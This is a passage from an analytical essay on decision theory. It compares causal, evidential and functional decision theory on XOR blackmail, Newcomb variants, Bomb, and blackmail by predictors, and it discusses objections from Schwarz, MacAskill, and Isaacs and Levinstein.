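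CDT and FDT agents that have refused to pay, and do have termites, give different answers when someone asks what would have happened if they had paid. As Yudkowsky and Soares describe it, the CDT agent answers that it would still have received the letter and had termites, and would have lost another $1,000, which would mean that an infallible predictor had made a mistake. The FDT agent answers that the predictor would have foreseen the payment and sent no letter. Its house would still have had termites, but it would have learned about them some other way. The CDT agent's odd answer does it no harm here, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the same habit of imagining a different act alongside an unchanged prediction costs it the million in Newcomb's problem.

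### Changing the prize and changing the message

In the visit-only case, a one-boxer is 99 times as likely as a two-boxer to receive a visit. In XOR blackmail, a payer is likewise 99 times as likely as a refuser to receive a letter. But one-boxing is better than two-boxing by $97,999, while paying is worse than refusing by $990.

The formula for ex ante value can be rearranged to separate these effects:

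V(π) = Σ P(s) · U(s, no visit) + Σ P(s) · v(π, s) · [U(π, s, visit) − U(s, no visit)]

The first sum is the agent's expected payoff if nobody ever visited, and it is the same for every policy. The term in square brackets is what a visit adds in a given state of the world. In the visit-only case, a visit adds $1,000,000 for a one-boxer, so raising the chance of a visit is worth a great deal. In XOR blackmail, the letter adds nothing for a refuser, who would have had termites even if it hadn't arrived, and it subtracts $1,000 for a payer. Multiplying by the chance of a letter gives zero for the refuser and −$990 for the payer.

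A policy can therefore cause two kinds of selection. In prize-changing selection, the policy affects whether the agent gets something it would otherwise lack, such as a box containing a million dollars or a ride out of the desert, and so can make the agent better off. In message-changing selection, the policy affects only which states of the world come with a message, so it can help the agent only through what the agent does with the information.

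That exception matters less here than it might seem. A refuser with termites gets a free, reliable warning, which would be useful if termites were cheaper to treat early. But a payer who knows about the scheme learns just as much when no letter comes, because a payer without termites would have received one. With an infallible predictor, both policies reveal whether there are termites. A letter means termites for a refuser and no termites for a payer, who is charged $1,000 after receiving it.

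The summoning argument needs prize-changing selection. Its premises establish that the chance of a visit differs between policies, and XOR blackmail satisfies them all because the predictor decides whether to write using a forecast that tracks the policy. This does not mean that an agent should adopt whichever policy brings the letter that reports a sound house. Comparing the policies by their ex ante value prevents that mistake because it also counts the agents who would pay but never receive a letter because their houses are infested.

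### The charge that EDT manages the news

David Lewis complained in 1981 that EDT recommends "managing the news", choosing acts for what they reveal rather than what they cause. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think he was right about EDT but chose the wrong example. Lewis relied on Newcomb's problem, but FDT also recommends one-boxing there without valuing acts as news, so one-boxing doesn't show that a theory manages the news. They want an example where EDT recommends something plainly unreasonable and its rivals do not.

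XOR blackmail comes close to meeting that standard, and Isaacs and Levinstein accept it as evidence for the charge. They prefer their own case, partly because it has no exotic predictor. John's captors have tossed a fair coin in private. They will free him if it landed heads and torture him if tails. Before he learns the result, he goes through two rounds in a cell, and a light flashes in each. The light is red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails and 10% probability if it landed heads. Otherwise it is green. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the device so that any later light will also be red. The captors then erase his memory of the round. John is certain that he always makes the same choice on seeing red, and he now sees a red light.

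If John doesn't pay, the red light means he will be tortured with probability 0.9. If he does pay, he may be in the second round, looking at a light that he rigged in the first, and a rigged light is no evidence about the coin. Paying therefore lowers his estimate of the chance of torture, and an EDT agent that cares enough about torture will pay the dollar. But the coin has already landed, and payers are tortured half the time, just as non-payers are. Under both CDT and FDT, John should keep his money.

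Their argument depends on how John should reason when he doesn't know which round he is in. Some philosophers hold that when John sees a red light, he learns only that he sees red at least once. On that view, the chance of torture is about 84% whether he pays or not, so EDT gives him no reason to pay. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid this problem by adding a second coin toss that makes one of the two lights bright and the other dim. No two lights can now look the same to John, and the major theories of self-locating belief agree that the chance of torture is 86.7% if he pays and 90% if he doesn't. The difference is small, but it is enough for EDT to recommend paying a dollar to reduce the risk of torture.

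John's payment works like the homeowner's. In both cases, an agent with a policy of paying receives the message more often, but each message is less alarming. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to a company that warns its customers a day before each migraine and, for an extra fee, also sends some false warnings. Customers who pay the fee have less reason to worry about each warning, but they have just as many migraines. An EDT agent would not buy false warnings for the future, since its risk of a migraine would stay the same. But it might pay for evidence that it had bought some in the past, because the warning it has just received might then be false. John is in that position when he pays in the hope that he has already paid.

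Not every payment to avoid information is foolish in this way. Isaacs and Levinstein contrast John's dollar with payments, like the one for a blindfold in the transparent-box problem, that keep an EDT agent from making a choice it regards in advance as bad. The homeowner's filter on her post is similar, since it keeps her from later paying the predictor, which would prevent nothing.

Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, has objected to comparing the theory to an ostrich. He thinks the comparison fits only a theory that tells agents to manipulate their beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem wonderful. EDT doesn't recommend such a pill, because learning that you had taken it wouldn't be good news about anything else. Isaacs and Levinstein agree about the pill and don't want to argue over the definition of an ostrich. They object that John pays and gets only news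 in return, which Ahmed's definition doesn't address.

### Replies on behalf of EDT

One possible reply is to defend EDT's verdict. Among people who receive the predictor's letter, everyone who pays has a sound house and everyone who refuses has termites. It's hard to see why it would be irrational to want to be in the group that loses $1,000 rather than the one that loses $1,000,000.

But the predictor picked these groups. Suppose 10,000 homeowners would pay and 10,000 would refuse, and 100 in each group have termites. The predictor writes to 9,900 payers, all with sound houses, and to 100 refusers, all with termites. The comparison leaves out the 100 payers with termites, who get no letter, and the 9,900 refusers without termites, who lose nothing. Across all 20,000 homeowners, the payers lose $109.9 million and the refusers lose $100 million.

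An evidentialist can answer that the agent has received a letter, and that it would be perverse to ignore this when deciding. Counting homeowners doesn't settle this dispute, which is about whether ex ante value still matters after an observation. But the evidentialist must still explain the awkward fact that an EDT agent would have chosen in advance to refuse, and would have paid to make sure of it.

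Ellery Eells's proposal to stop EDT from managing the news became known as the tickle defence. In the smoking lesion problem, which works like Nozick's example of the scholarly son, a lesion makes people love smoking and usually also gives them lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Eells argued that the agent can feel its desire to smoke, the "tickle", before it acts. That desire is already the bad news, and once the agent has taken it into account, smoking gives it no further evidence about the lesion.

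Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an EDT agent would pay the predictor even if it knew itself perfectly. If the agent has the letter and is 99.9% sure it will pay, it gives termites a probability of only 0.1%. But the letter and a refusal together entail termites, so refusing would raise that probability to 100%. Knowing its own inclinations can break a statistical link between an agent's act and a state of the world, but not a link that holds without exception. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) applies the same idea to smoking. If an honest and all-knowing predictor tells an EDT agent that it either has the lesion and will smoke, or doesn't have it and won't smoke, the agent will abstain however well it understands its cravings.

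The tickle defence does better when the predictor can be wrong, although this depends on how it goes wrong. Suppose the predictor reads the agent's inclination perfectly, but one agent in a hundred slips at the last moment and acts against its inclination. An agent that receives the letter and finds itself inclined to pay can infer that its house has no termites. If it slipped and refused, the house would still have no termites and the agent would save $1,000. An agent that finds itself inclined to refuse can infer that its house has termites, and paying would not be evidence against them. Refusing is $1,000 better in both cases, and an EDT agent that knew its inclination would see this.

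So the claim that a self-aware agent's act gives it no further evidence holds for some predictors but not for the one in the original problem. The defence is also one of the repairs that make EDT take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so anyone who favours EDT because it recommends one-boxing would lose that recommendation as well as the recommendation to pay.

Richard Jeffrey suggested ratification, the rule that an agent should choose only an act it would still prefer on the assumption that it had decided on that act. This doesn't stop the homeowner from paying either, because an EDT agent that is sure it will pay still prefers paying. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the only way to make an EDT agent refuse is to have it give paying a probability of zero, which leaves the expected value of paying undefined. They object, following James Joyce, that someone would have to identify the right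 act first and then train the agent to be certain of it, so the theory would contribute nothing to the choice. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that ratification would plausibly change EDT's verdict for John in his cell, but they distrust it because in some problems no available act satisfies it.

A predictor might make its forecast by simulating the agent reading the letter. The simulation would have to include the letter whether or not the house had termites, so a simulated agent could learn nothing about the house from receiving it. In *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, Treutlein (2017) argues that an agent that can't tell whether it is the simulated one will reason from a more impartial position, and so more like an updateless agent. This would give an evidentialist a reason to discount the letter without giving up EDT. The argument applies only if the predictor works by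 simulation and the agent can't tell whether it is in the simulation.

In *anthropic uncertainty in the evidential blackmail problem*, a LessWrong discussion, one commenter compares blackmail to a violent attack. Someone who hated causal decision theorists could attack them, and their losses would not show that CDT was mistaken. This is a good reason not to fault a theory for losses its adherents suffer because they hold it. But the predictor in XOR blackmail responds to whether an agent would pay, whatever theory the agent holds. It would collect from a CDT agent with a habit of paying, but not from an EDT agent that somehow came to refuse.

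Causal decision theorists also have little standing to treat voluntary losses as decisive against EDT. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a single choice in which following CDT loses money in expectation, then extends it to a Dutch book, a sequence of choices that together guarantee a loss. If paying for nothing refutes EDT, these cases count against CDT as well. They don't make paying the predictor any more sensible, and someone who accepts both arguments has a reason to look for a third theory.

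### The Ultimate Newcomb's Problem

Yudkowsky devised a harder test, in which the message is a coincidence between two numbers. In the version in *Nate Soares on the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem*, the small box holds $1,000, and the big box is transparent and holds a number. The agent cannot tell in time whether the number is prime. Omega pays the agent $1,000,000 if the number is prime, and it chose a prime if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only the big box. A third party, Omicron, draws a number at random each day and pays the agent $2,000,000 if that number is composite, meaning that it has factors other than 1 and itself. Today, Omicron's number happens to match the one in the big box.

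A CDT agent takes both boxes for the extra $1,000. An EDT agent also takes both, but because it expects to get Omicron's money if it does. Since the two numbers are the same, taking both boxes is evidence that Omicron's number is composite, so the agent expects $2,001,000 from taking both and $1,000,000 from taking one. An FDT agent takes only the big box, because its decision procedure affects the number Omega chose but not the number Omicron drew at random.

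To compare the theories over many days, Soares assumes that Omega uses Omicron's number whenever that is consistent with a correct prediction. The table is also based on the assumption that half of Omicron's draws are composite.

| Theory | Omicron draws a composite | Omicron draws a prime | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Numbers match: $2,001,000 | Numbers differ: $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| EDT | Numbers match: $2,001,000 | Numbers differ: $1,000,000 | $1,500,500 |
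| FDT | Numbers differ: $3,000,000 | Numbers match: $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |

The EDT agent takes only the big box when the numbers differ, because its choice then gives it no evidence about Omicron's draw. So when Omicron draws a prime, Omega has to find a different prime for this agent. If the numbers matched, the agent would take both boxes and the prediction would be wrong.

On days when the numbers match, the EDT agent receives $2,001,000 and the FDT agent receives $1,000,000. The EDT agent's policy doesn't make composite draws more common. It ensures that the numbers match only on days when Omicron was going to pay anyway, just as a payer's policy ensures that letters go only to sound houses. Comparing the theories only on matching days therefore makes EDT look better when it isn't. FDT comes out ahead overall because Omega's million depends on the policy, and the FDT agent collects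 it every day.

Several commenters object that the problem doesn't specify how Omega chooses among the numbers available to it, and that the averages depend on this. One points out that Omega could respond to a composite draw by showing the EDT agent a prime. The numbers would differ, the agent would take one box, and the prediction would be correct. If Omega always did this, an EDT agent would never see matching numbers and would earn as much as an FDT agent. Soares allows that the ranking can become a tie in such cases, but holds that the missing rule doesn't affect what each theory recommends when the numbers match.

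Another commenter asks what Omega does on days when it cannot match Omicron's number, and suggests it may try again the next day. This different visiting rule can reverse the result. Suppose Omega lets each agent play only once, on the first day when it can match the numbers, and Omicron pays only on the day of the game. An agent whose policy is to take one box will play on a day when Omicron has drawn a prime and leave with $1,000,000, while an agent whose policy is to take both will play on a day when Omicron has drawn a composite and leave with $2,001,000. Omicron's draws are as random as before, but the agent's policy now determines which draw it plays on, so an FDT agent would take both boxes too.

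## Choosing in a situation that one's policy would have prevented

FDT and CDT agree about XOR blackmail, where the predictor has no power to harm the homeowner, but disagree about blackmailers who can carry out a threat. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a blackmailer with information that incriminates both her and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running. She doesn't want to expose herself, so she runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay.

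Mechanical blackmail works like the virus that Soares and Fallenstein describe. CDT and EDT recommend paying once the demand has come, so the blackmailer targets agents who follow those theories. An FDT agent would refuse even after receiving a demand, so it would rarely receive one. But if a demand does come, the agent has to keep to a policy whose whole purpose was to prevent it.

### When refusing is the better policy

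Suppose the blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens a harm that would cost the agent $100,000. Her forecasts are wrong with probability ε, whether the agent would pay or refuse, and she threatens only the people she expects to pay. A payer then receives a threat with probability 1 − ε and loses $1,000 × (1 − ε) on average. A refuser receives one only when she makes a mistake, and loses $100,000 × ε on average. Refusing is better ex ante if

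100,000ε < 1,000(1 − ε),

that is, if ε is below 1/101, or about 0.99%. For a demand D and a harm H, the limit is D/(D + H). The virus had a limit of 40%, because the demand was two-thirds of the loss. Blackmailers who ask for little and threaten a great deal have to be much more accurate before refusing makes sense.

| Circumstances | Payer's expected loss | Refuser's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
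| Before the forecast, ε = 0.1% | $999 | $100 |
| Before the forecast, ε = 1% | $990 | $1,000 |
| Before the forecast, ε = 5% | $950 | $5,000 |
| After a threat has arrived | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Blackmailer threatens everyone | $1,000 | $100,000 |

Once a threat has arrived, paying costs $99,000 less than refusing, however small ε is. The same is true if the blackmailer threatens everyone regardless of what she predicts, but then refusing prevents nothing, and all of the theories recommend paying. A CDT agent that has been threatened treats these two situations alike, while an FDT agent considers whether the threat depended on a prediction of its response. If the FDT agent can't tell, it has to weigh the possibilities. Against a blackmailer who either predicts perfectly or threatens everyone, refusing is the better policy only if the chance that she threatens everyone is below 1%.

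Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a blackmailer who makes mistakes, so that a payer always receives the demand and a refuser receives it with probability 0.09%. A refuser then loses $900 on average and a payer loses $1,000, so an FDT agent refuses, even when it has received the demand and knows that the blackmailer's forecast was wrong. They add that the agent would pay if the error rate were 0.011%. This looks like a misprint for 0.11%, since a refuser would lose only $110 on average at 0.011% and $1,100 at 0.11%. FDT's advice depends on the error rate and isn't a general rule against giving in to threats.

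### A demand for one dollar

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines an agent with a secret that would ruin it if exposed, which it can prevent by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely reliable, but not infallible, at predicting whether the agent would pay, so even an agent that would refuse might receive the demand. The agent is certain that it will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing can't deter anyone in future.

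Schwarz thinks the agent should obviously pay. The FDT agent refuses because agents who refuse are unlikely to be blackmailed. Schwarz doesn't see how that could matter to someone who is already being blackmailed, since "not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

One reader correctly objected that FDT would recommend paying if the demand were small enough and the blackmailer fallible enough. If ruin costs $100,000, refusing a $1 demand is the better policy only if the blackmailer errs less than about once in 100,000 forecasts. Schwarz answered, also correctly, that FDT would still recommend refusing if the blackmailer were reliable enough. At one error in a million, a refuser loses 10 cents on average and a payer loses almost exactly $1. Refusing therefore saves about 90 cents on average, but the rare refuser who receives a demand loses $100,000.

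A defender of FDT can reply that the agent's choice determines which situations can occur. The blackmailer predicts what the agent's procedure will return, and she sends the demand if it is "pay" but almost certainly sends nothing if it is "refuse". The agent should therefore compare losing $1 with a very small chance of losing $100,000. Schwarz compares losing $1 with losing $100,000 for certain, because he starts from the point where the agent has already received the demand.

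Schwarz concedes that his example isn't much of an objection, because neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. Soares and Fallenstein offer a more general argument. An agent that chooses among policies can always choose one that responds to each observation as a conditioning agent would, but a conditioning agent can't always do what the best policy requires. Choosing among policies therefore never gives a lower ex ante value than conditioning does. Schwarz could accept this and still say that ex ante value is the wrong thing to maximise once the demand has been made.

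Schwarz offers another explanation of why refusing can seem sensible. A proud agent might prefer to bring the blackmailer down with it, and CDT would then recommend refusing. The blackmailer would foresee this and leave the agent alone. In the example with a $1,000 demand, the agent would have to value its pride at more than $99,000. Schwarz says he would build a CDT agent that cared what happened to others if he were designing one for a world like ours. One reader complained that this erases the distinction between an agent's goals and its strategy for reaching them. Schwarz's explanation also implies that the intuition in favour of refusing may come from what people value, in which case it is weak evidence for FDT.

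Another reader's example, which Schwarz restates, concerns a benefit that the agent already has. On Monday, Alice pays Fred $20. On Friday, she asks him to give back $9 and convinces him that she had worked out on Monday what FDT would recommend he do. She found that it would recommend returning the $9, and she would have paid him only $10 if it had recommended keeping the money. An FDT agent compares ending up with $11 to ending up with $10, and so returns the $9, although he has $20 in his pocket and Alice can't take any of it. The transparent-box problem has the same structure, but there the agent keeps a fortune, which makes giving up the smaller sum feel like a modest sacrifice.

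### What "if I refused" means

Now suppose the blackmailer never makes a mistake. She never threatens an agent that would refuse, so no agent can both receive a threat and refuse it. But an agent that has been threatened still has to ask what would happen if it refused.

As in XOR blackmail, a CDT agent imagines acting differently while the forecast stays the same, and concludes that refusing would cost it $100,000. An EDT agent can't put a value on refusing, because the probability of being threatened and refusing is zero. An FDT agent imagines a scenario in which the blackmailer sends no threat.

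Schwarz points out that the FDT agent evaluates refusing by considering only cases in which it doesn't refuse, because it has nothing to refuse. "If I refused" can't mean this in English, because it is trivially true that if the agent refused, it would refuse. He recommends that Yudkowsky and Soares drop their claims about what would happen if the agent performed the act, and say instead that an agent ought to judge an act by supposing that FDT recommends it. This is clearer, but it requires more justification. Everyone agrees that the consequences of refusing bear on whether to refuse, but defenders of the theory must also argue that the consequences of FDT's recommending refusal are relevant.

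Yudkowsky and Soares accept that FDT agents imagine impossible things, but reply that CDT agents do too. A deterministic CDT agent can only take one act, and it chooses by imagining that it takes others. When it faces an infallible predictor, it also imagines outwitting the predictor, which never happens. An FDT agent imagines having seen something other than what it saw. Yudkowsky and Soares think the useful question is which way of imagining impossible things leaves agents better off.

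Schwarz has a more technical worry, that supposing a procedure returns something it doesn't is like supposing a mathematical falsehood. Mathematicians do this when they argue by contradiction, but anything can be derived from a mathematical falsehood. An FDT agent that reasoned this way could conclude both that two-boxing would leave the opaque box empty and that it would leave a million in it. Schwarz also doubts that an agent could make such a supposition and keep its probabilities coherent, because it would still be certain of elementary arithmetic that contradicts the supposition.

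Schwarz suggests replacing the mathematical supposition with an ordinary one, "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem." This could be true or false without any theorem changing. The revised theory would still recommend refusing blackmail, since a predictor would be unlikely to threaten the kind of agent who refuses. The recommendation to refuse is therefore controversial for reasons other than the obscurity of FDT's formula. Schwarz notes that Justin Fisher and David Gauthier had already proposed theories that evaluate dispositions, both with such cases in mind.

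The two suppositions lead to different choices in a case that Schwarz calls Procreation. An agent knows that having children would make its life miserable, but has reason to believe that its father followed FDT and faced the same choice. If FDT recommended against having children, the agent would probably not exist, and it would rather exist in misery than not at all. Schwarz concludes that an FDT agent would have children, while a CDT agent would not and would have a much better life. An agent that considered only its own disposition could also remain childless, since its disposition does not affect what its father did.

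Readers have questioned whether the case is coherent. If the father faced the same choice, his existence must have depended on his own father's choice, and so on back to an ancestor with no such reason to have children. Schwarz answers that the agent only needs reason to believe that its father's choice was the same. Another reader thinks the comparison is unfair because the CDT agent can remain childless and still exist, an option the FDT agent seems to lack. But the FDT agent already exists when it chooses, and the two theories disagree about whether it lacks that option.

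### Outcomes that a decision rules out

In the LessWrong post *"Fake Options" in Newcomb's Problem*, a two-boxer sees four possible outcomes in the payoff table. A one-boxer treats the two in which Omega is wrong as impossible, which leaves $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. According to the post, taking the excluded outcomes seriously means failing to believe the problem's description of Omega.

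Crossing out outcomes can lead to bad decisions, however. A comment on the post paraphrases a warning from Drescher about a rational pedestrian who never walks into oncoming traffic. The pedestrian might infer from this that being hit by a car is impossible, so crossing now must be safe. The commenter distinguishes what is impossible because of a known fact about the world from what is impossible only because the agent will never choose it. An agent that treats the second kind as settled while it is still choosing loses its reason to choose well.

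An agent facing an infallible blackmailer can rule out being threatened and refusing. Either it is threatened and pays $1,000, or it would refuse and isn't threatened, which costs nothing. Refusing is the better of these two. But if the agent has received a threat, it can also rule out the outcome without a threat. Only paying is then left, so the agent has nothing to decide. It could infer that it will pay, much as the pedestrian could infer that it won't be hit. Under FDT, the agent should not use that inference as a premise in deciding whether to pay.

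Soares's slogan is that decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent. A reader quotes him under Schwarz's post as claiming that "all decision-making power comes from the ability to induce contradictions". A program that chooses between $1 and $100 compares them so that its taking the $1 would be a contradiction. The slogan applies to situations as well as acts. If an agent's procedure returns "refuse" and the blackmailer never errs, the agent's receiving a threat is a contradiction too. Anyone who asks the agent to choose after it has received a threat is therefore describing a situation that cannot happen.

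The same reader uses this to dismiss most of Schwarz's examples, since they seem to show FDT doing worse only in situations that an FDT agent could never be in. Schwarz answers that all of his predictors are fallible, so the situations are possible. This limits how far the slogan applies. If the error rate is above zero, refusing makes threats rare but not impossible, and some agents will refuse and suffer the harm. The case for refusing then depends on how much weight a threatened agent should still give to the more common outcome of receiving no threat.

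### Three rules for filling transparent boxes

If both boxes are transparent, Omega can use its predictions in at least three ways. It might consider only what the agent would do on seeing a full box, as in Drescher's version, or only what the agent would do on seeing an empty one. Or it might fill the box only if the agent would take one box in both cases. The table gives the payoff under each rule, assuming that Omega never errs. "One-boxing" on seeing an empty box means taking it and leaving the $1,000.

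| Policy | Omega considers a full box | Omega considers an empty box | Omega requires one-boxing in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box in both cases | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One-box if full, two-box if empty | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Two-box if full, one-box if empty | $0 | $1,001,000 | $0 |
| Two-box in both cases | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

When Omega considers only the agent's response to an empty box, the best policy is to take both boxes if the million is there and to leave the $1,000 if it isn't. An FDT agent that sees two full boxes should then take both, as a CDT agent would. So an FDT agent that sees the million has to know which hypothetical response Omega used before it can decide whether to leave the $1,000.

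This helps to explain a long argument in the comments on *"Fake Options" in Newcomb's Problem* about what an agent should do on seeing an empty box. One commenter says that the agent should take only that box, and that an agent prepared to do so will never see it empty. Another says that if the box is empty, the event that was never supposed to happen has happened, so the agent should accept the evidence and take the $1,000.

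The first commenter assumes that Omega leaves the box empty whenever it could do so and still be right. On that assumption, an agent gets the million by being prepared to leave the $1,000. In Drescher's version, Omega ignores what the agent would do on seeing an empty box, so leaving the $1,000 gains nothing, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree that an FDT agent should take it. Agreeing on Omega's rule would not settle the argument, because the commenters also disagree about what an agent should conclude from seeing an empty box. The second thinks that an agent that sees one and still intends to leave the $1,000 has learned that Omega is fallible. The first thinks that the agent must not let any explanation of what it sees change what it does.

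### Whether FDT ignores what the agent sees

Yudkowsky and Soares say that an FDT agent that refuses to pay after receiving a threat is still using the evidence, even though it can seem to be ignoring it. The agent's procedure has a separate output for each thing it might observe, and from the threat the agent learns that it is now computing the output for that case. It still considers the outcomes in which no threat arrives, because those also depend on the output it is computing.

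For most decisions, an agent makes the same choice whether or not it conditions on its observation when evaluating its options. Suppose an agent sees rain and considers taking an umbrella. Its output on seeing rain affects only what happens on rainy days, so dry days add the same value to both choices. The agent takes the umbrella under either method. The two methods give different answers only when the output for one observation affects what happens in other situations, for instance because someone has predicted it.

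If an FDT agent held its observations fixed instead, it would behave differently in nearly every case where FDT is distinctive. It would take both transparent boxes, because every scenario it considered would have a full box. It would pay a fallible blackmailer, two-box after Omega arrives in the visit-only case, and refuse to pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. It would still one-box in the standard Newcomb problem, where it observes nothing that reveals the prediction.

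If FDT held the letter fixed in XOR blackmail, it would pay the predictor, as EDT mistakenly does. FDT refuses to pay only because it doesn't assume that the letter arrives in scenarios where the predictor would not have sent it. A defender of FDT therefore can't satisfy Schwarz by giving up the theory's treatment of observations and still keep its refusal to pay.

### Bomb

The philosopher Will MacAskill devised a case that makes the consequences of this treatment of observations as bad as possible. An agent is the last person in the universe and must take one of two boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left is free, but the agent can see a bomb in it and will burn slowly to death if it takes that box. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there because it predicted that the agent would take Right. If it had predicted Left, it would have left the box empty. The predictor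 makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions.

Suppose the predictor predicted what the agent would do on seeing the bomb. An agent whose policy is to take Right will almost always find a bomb in Left and pay $100. If its policy is instead to take Left, it will almost always find Left empty and pay nothing, but it has one chance in a trillion trillion of finding the bomb and burning to death. Judged before the prediction is made, taking Left is the better policy unless the agent values its life at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. If it values its life at $10 million, the risk costs it about a thousandth of a trillionth of a cent. FDT recommends taking Left even when the agent can see the bomb.

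MacAskill considers this a decisive objection. The agent would be choosing an agonising death to save $100. No one else is alive to benefit or be deterred, and no one will predict the agent's behaviour again, so the usual reasons for keeping to a policy that harms the agent don't apply.

The example depends on which situation the predictor considered. If it had predicted what the agent would do on seeing Left *empty*, the agent could take Left when it was empty and Right when it contained a bomb. The predictor would foresee that the agent would take an empty Left, and would leave it empty. The agent would almost never pay and would never burn. FDT would recommend this policy, so an agent following FDT would take Right if it saw the bomb.

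Defenders of FDT give two incompatible replies. Some accept that the agent will burn to death and say that its policy is still right because it saves $100 in almost every possible case. Others say that if the agent takes Left, the predictor will have foreseen it, so there will never have been a bomb. The second reply would be reasonable if the predictor were infallible, since the case would then be contradictory. But MacAskill's predictor can make mistakes, and an agent that takes Left with the bomb in front of it is in a case where the predictor has made one. One critic imagines a cosmic ray that causes an agent who was about to take Right to grab Left instead, in which case the bomb would obviously explode. Only the first reply addresses MacAskill's case as he describes it, and it requires the agent to die for the sake of outcomes in cases it knows it is not in.

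A real agent should also doubt the story. If it fully intends to take Left and still sees a bomb, it is more reasonable to suspect that someone has misled it about the predictor than to suppose that a one-in-a-trillion-trillion event has happened. An agent that values its life at $10 million should take Right, even by FDT's standards, if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 100,000 chance that the bomb would be there whatever it would choose. MacAskill can stipulate that the agent has no such doubts, but readers may find it hard to set their own aside, which may explain some of the horror at FDT's advice.

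Bomb and Schwarz's one-dollar blackmail also differ from Parfit's hitchhiker in a way that the ex ante calculation leaves out. The hitchhiker who pays in the city has already been rescued, so the policy has worked, and paying makes the driver's forecast correct. The agent who refuses the blackmailer and the agent who takes Left are following policies that have already failed to keep them out of these situations, and their choices make the predictor's forecasts wrong. The claim that a choice settles which situations can occur is easier to accept when the choice is consistent with the forecast. Someone might therefore recommend paying the driver and still reject FDT's advice about the bomb. But they would need a reason for treating the cases differently, because in both the agent accepts a loss in its actual situation to follow a policy that was better beforehand.

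### Reading FDT as a theory of commitment

One way to resolve the impasse is to treat FDT as a theory of what to commit to, and use a rival theory to judge which choices are rational. CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend making a binding commitment to refuse blackmail if the agent can do so before the blackmailer makes her forecast. An agent can't foresee every such case, so it might make one general commitment now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. It would then refuse the blackmailer, pay the driver and take Left, much as an FDT agent would.

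The agent could take Left out of loyalty to its earlier self, while admitting that taking Right would be better for it once it has seen the bomb. It wouldn't have to believe that its choice affects the past. People sometimes get up early because they resolved to the night before, even though they would rather stay in bed. It is a psychological question whether anyone could keep such a resolution when it meant burning to death.

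This reading preserves much of what Schwarz and MacAskill argue. If the agent takes Left because of its commitment, they can still be right about what is best for someone looking at the bomb. Yudkowsky and Soares would not be satisfied, because they present FDT as an account of rational choice and consider it an advantage that an FDT agent needs no act of commitment. The two readings also differ on what an agent should do if it has never committed itself to anything. Under FDT, it should take Left. On the commitment reading, it has no promise to keep, and making one with the bomb already in front of it would be absurd.

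Timing also causes trouble in a case that Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail. The researcher with the virus obtains a copy of the artificial agent's original source code, and the agent can then modify itself to refuse to pay. Before deciding whether to release the virus, the researcher tries to predict whether the agent will do so. An agent that began as a CDT agent sees no causal connection between its decision to modify itself and the researcher's conclusion from the old code. It reasons that if the researcher is going to release the virus anyway, it would be better off able to pay.

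An agent certain that the researcher expected it to remain unmodified would pay up to $49 million to avoid the modification, because refusing would cost $150 million and giving in would cost only $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein show that choosing among policies doesn't solve the problem if the agent still evaluates each policy by its causal effects. The agent must also recognise that the researcher is predicting the reasoning the agent is now carrying out.

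A general commitment made for causal reasons would therefore protect an agent only from predictors who take the commitment into account. A defender of the commitment reading can reply that this hardly matters for humans, because nobody has studied their earlier selves closely enough to predict whether they would commit. The reply is weaker for a program, because someone may have kept its original code and could use it to make that prediction.

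## Whether being offered more shows that one chooses better

All the theories recommend that an agent bind itself to one-box before Omega predicts its choice, if it can. They disagree about whether the wealth that follows is evidence that one-boxing is the rational choice.

Simon Burgess builds his treatment of Newcomb's problem on this point of agreement. He divides the problem into two stages, before and after the predictor gathers its information. The agent should commit to one-boxing in the first stage, while it can still influence the prediction, and take both boxes in the second, when it no longer can. Burgess thinks the first stage matters far more in practice, because nearly all the money depends on what agents do then.

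If Omega picks its players, an agent may not know whether Omega has already made its forecast. In the visit-only case, a CDT agent would gain far more by binding itself before the forecast than it would lose by binding itself afterwards, so it should bind itself if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 98,000 chance that the forecast is still to come.

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz distinguishes binding oneself from deciding. People who bind themselves turn their future selves into automatons that carry out a plan. The automaton takes one box without weighing its information and goals, so it makes no decision. Schwarz thinks a rational agent might end up one-boxing but can't rationally decide to. On this view, the summoning argument gives an agent a good reason to bind itself in advance but doesn't help a visited agent that still has to decide. Schwarz also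 doubts that everyone should bind themselves as a precaution, since a predictor could equally reward two-boxers.

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) contains a similar argument about ordinary bargains. People who are disposed to keep agreements, even when they would gain by breaking them, receive offers of cooperation that others do not. This holds even if other people can't read their dispositions perfectly, as long as they do better than guesswork. Gauthier concluded that it is rational both to have the disposition and to act on it. Schwarz could accept the first conclusion but not the second.

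### The argument from wealth

One-boxers have long teased two-boxers with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" They conclude that taking both boxes is irrational because everyone can foresee that one-boxers will usually end up far richer in Newcomb's problem.

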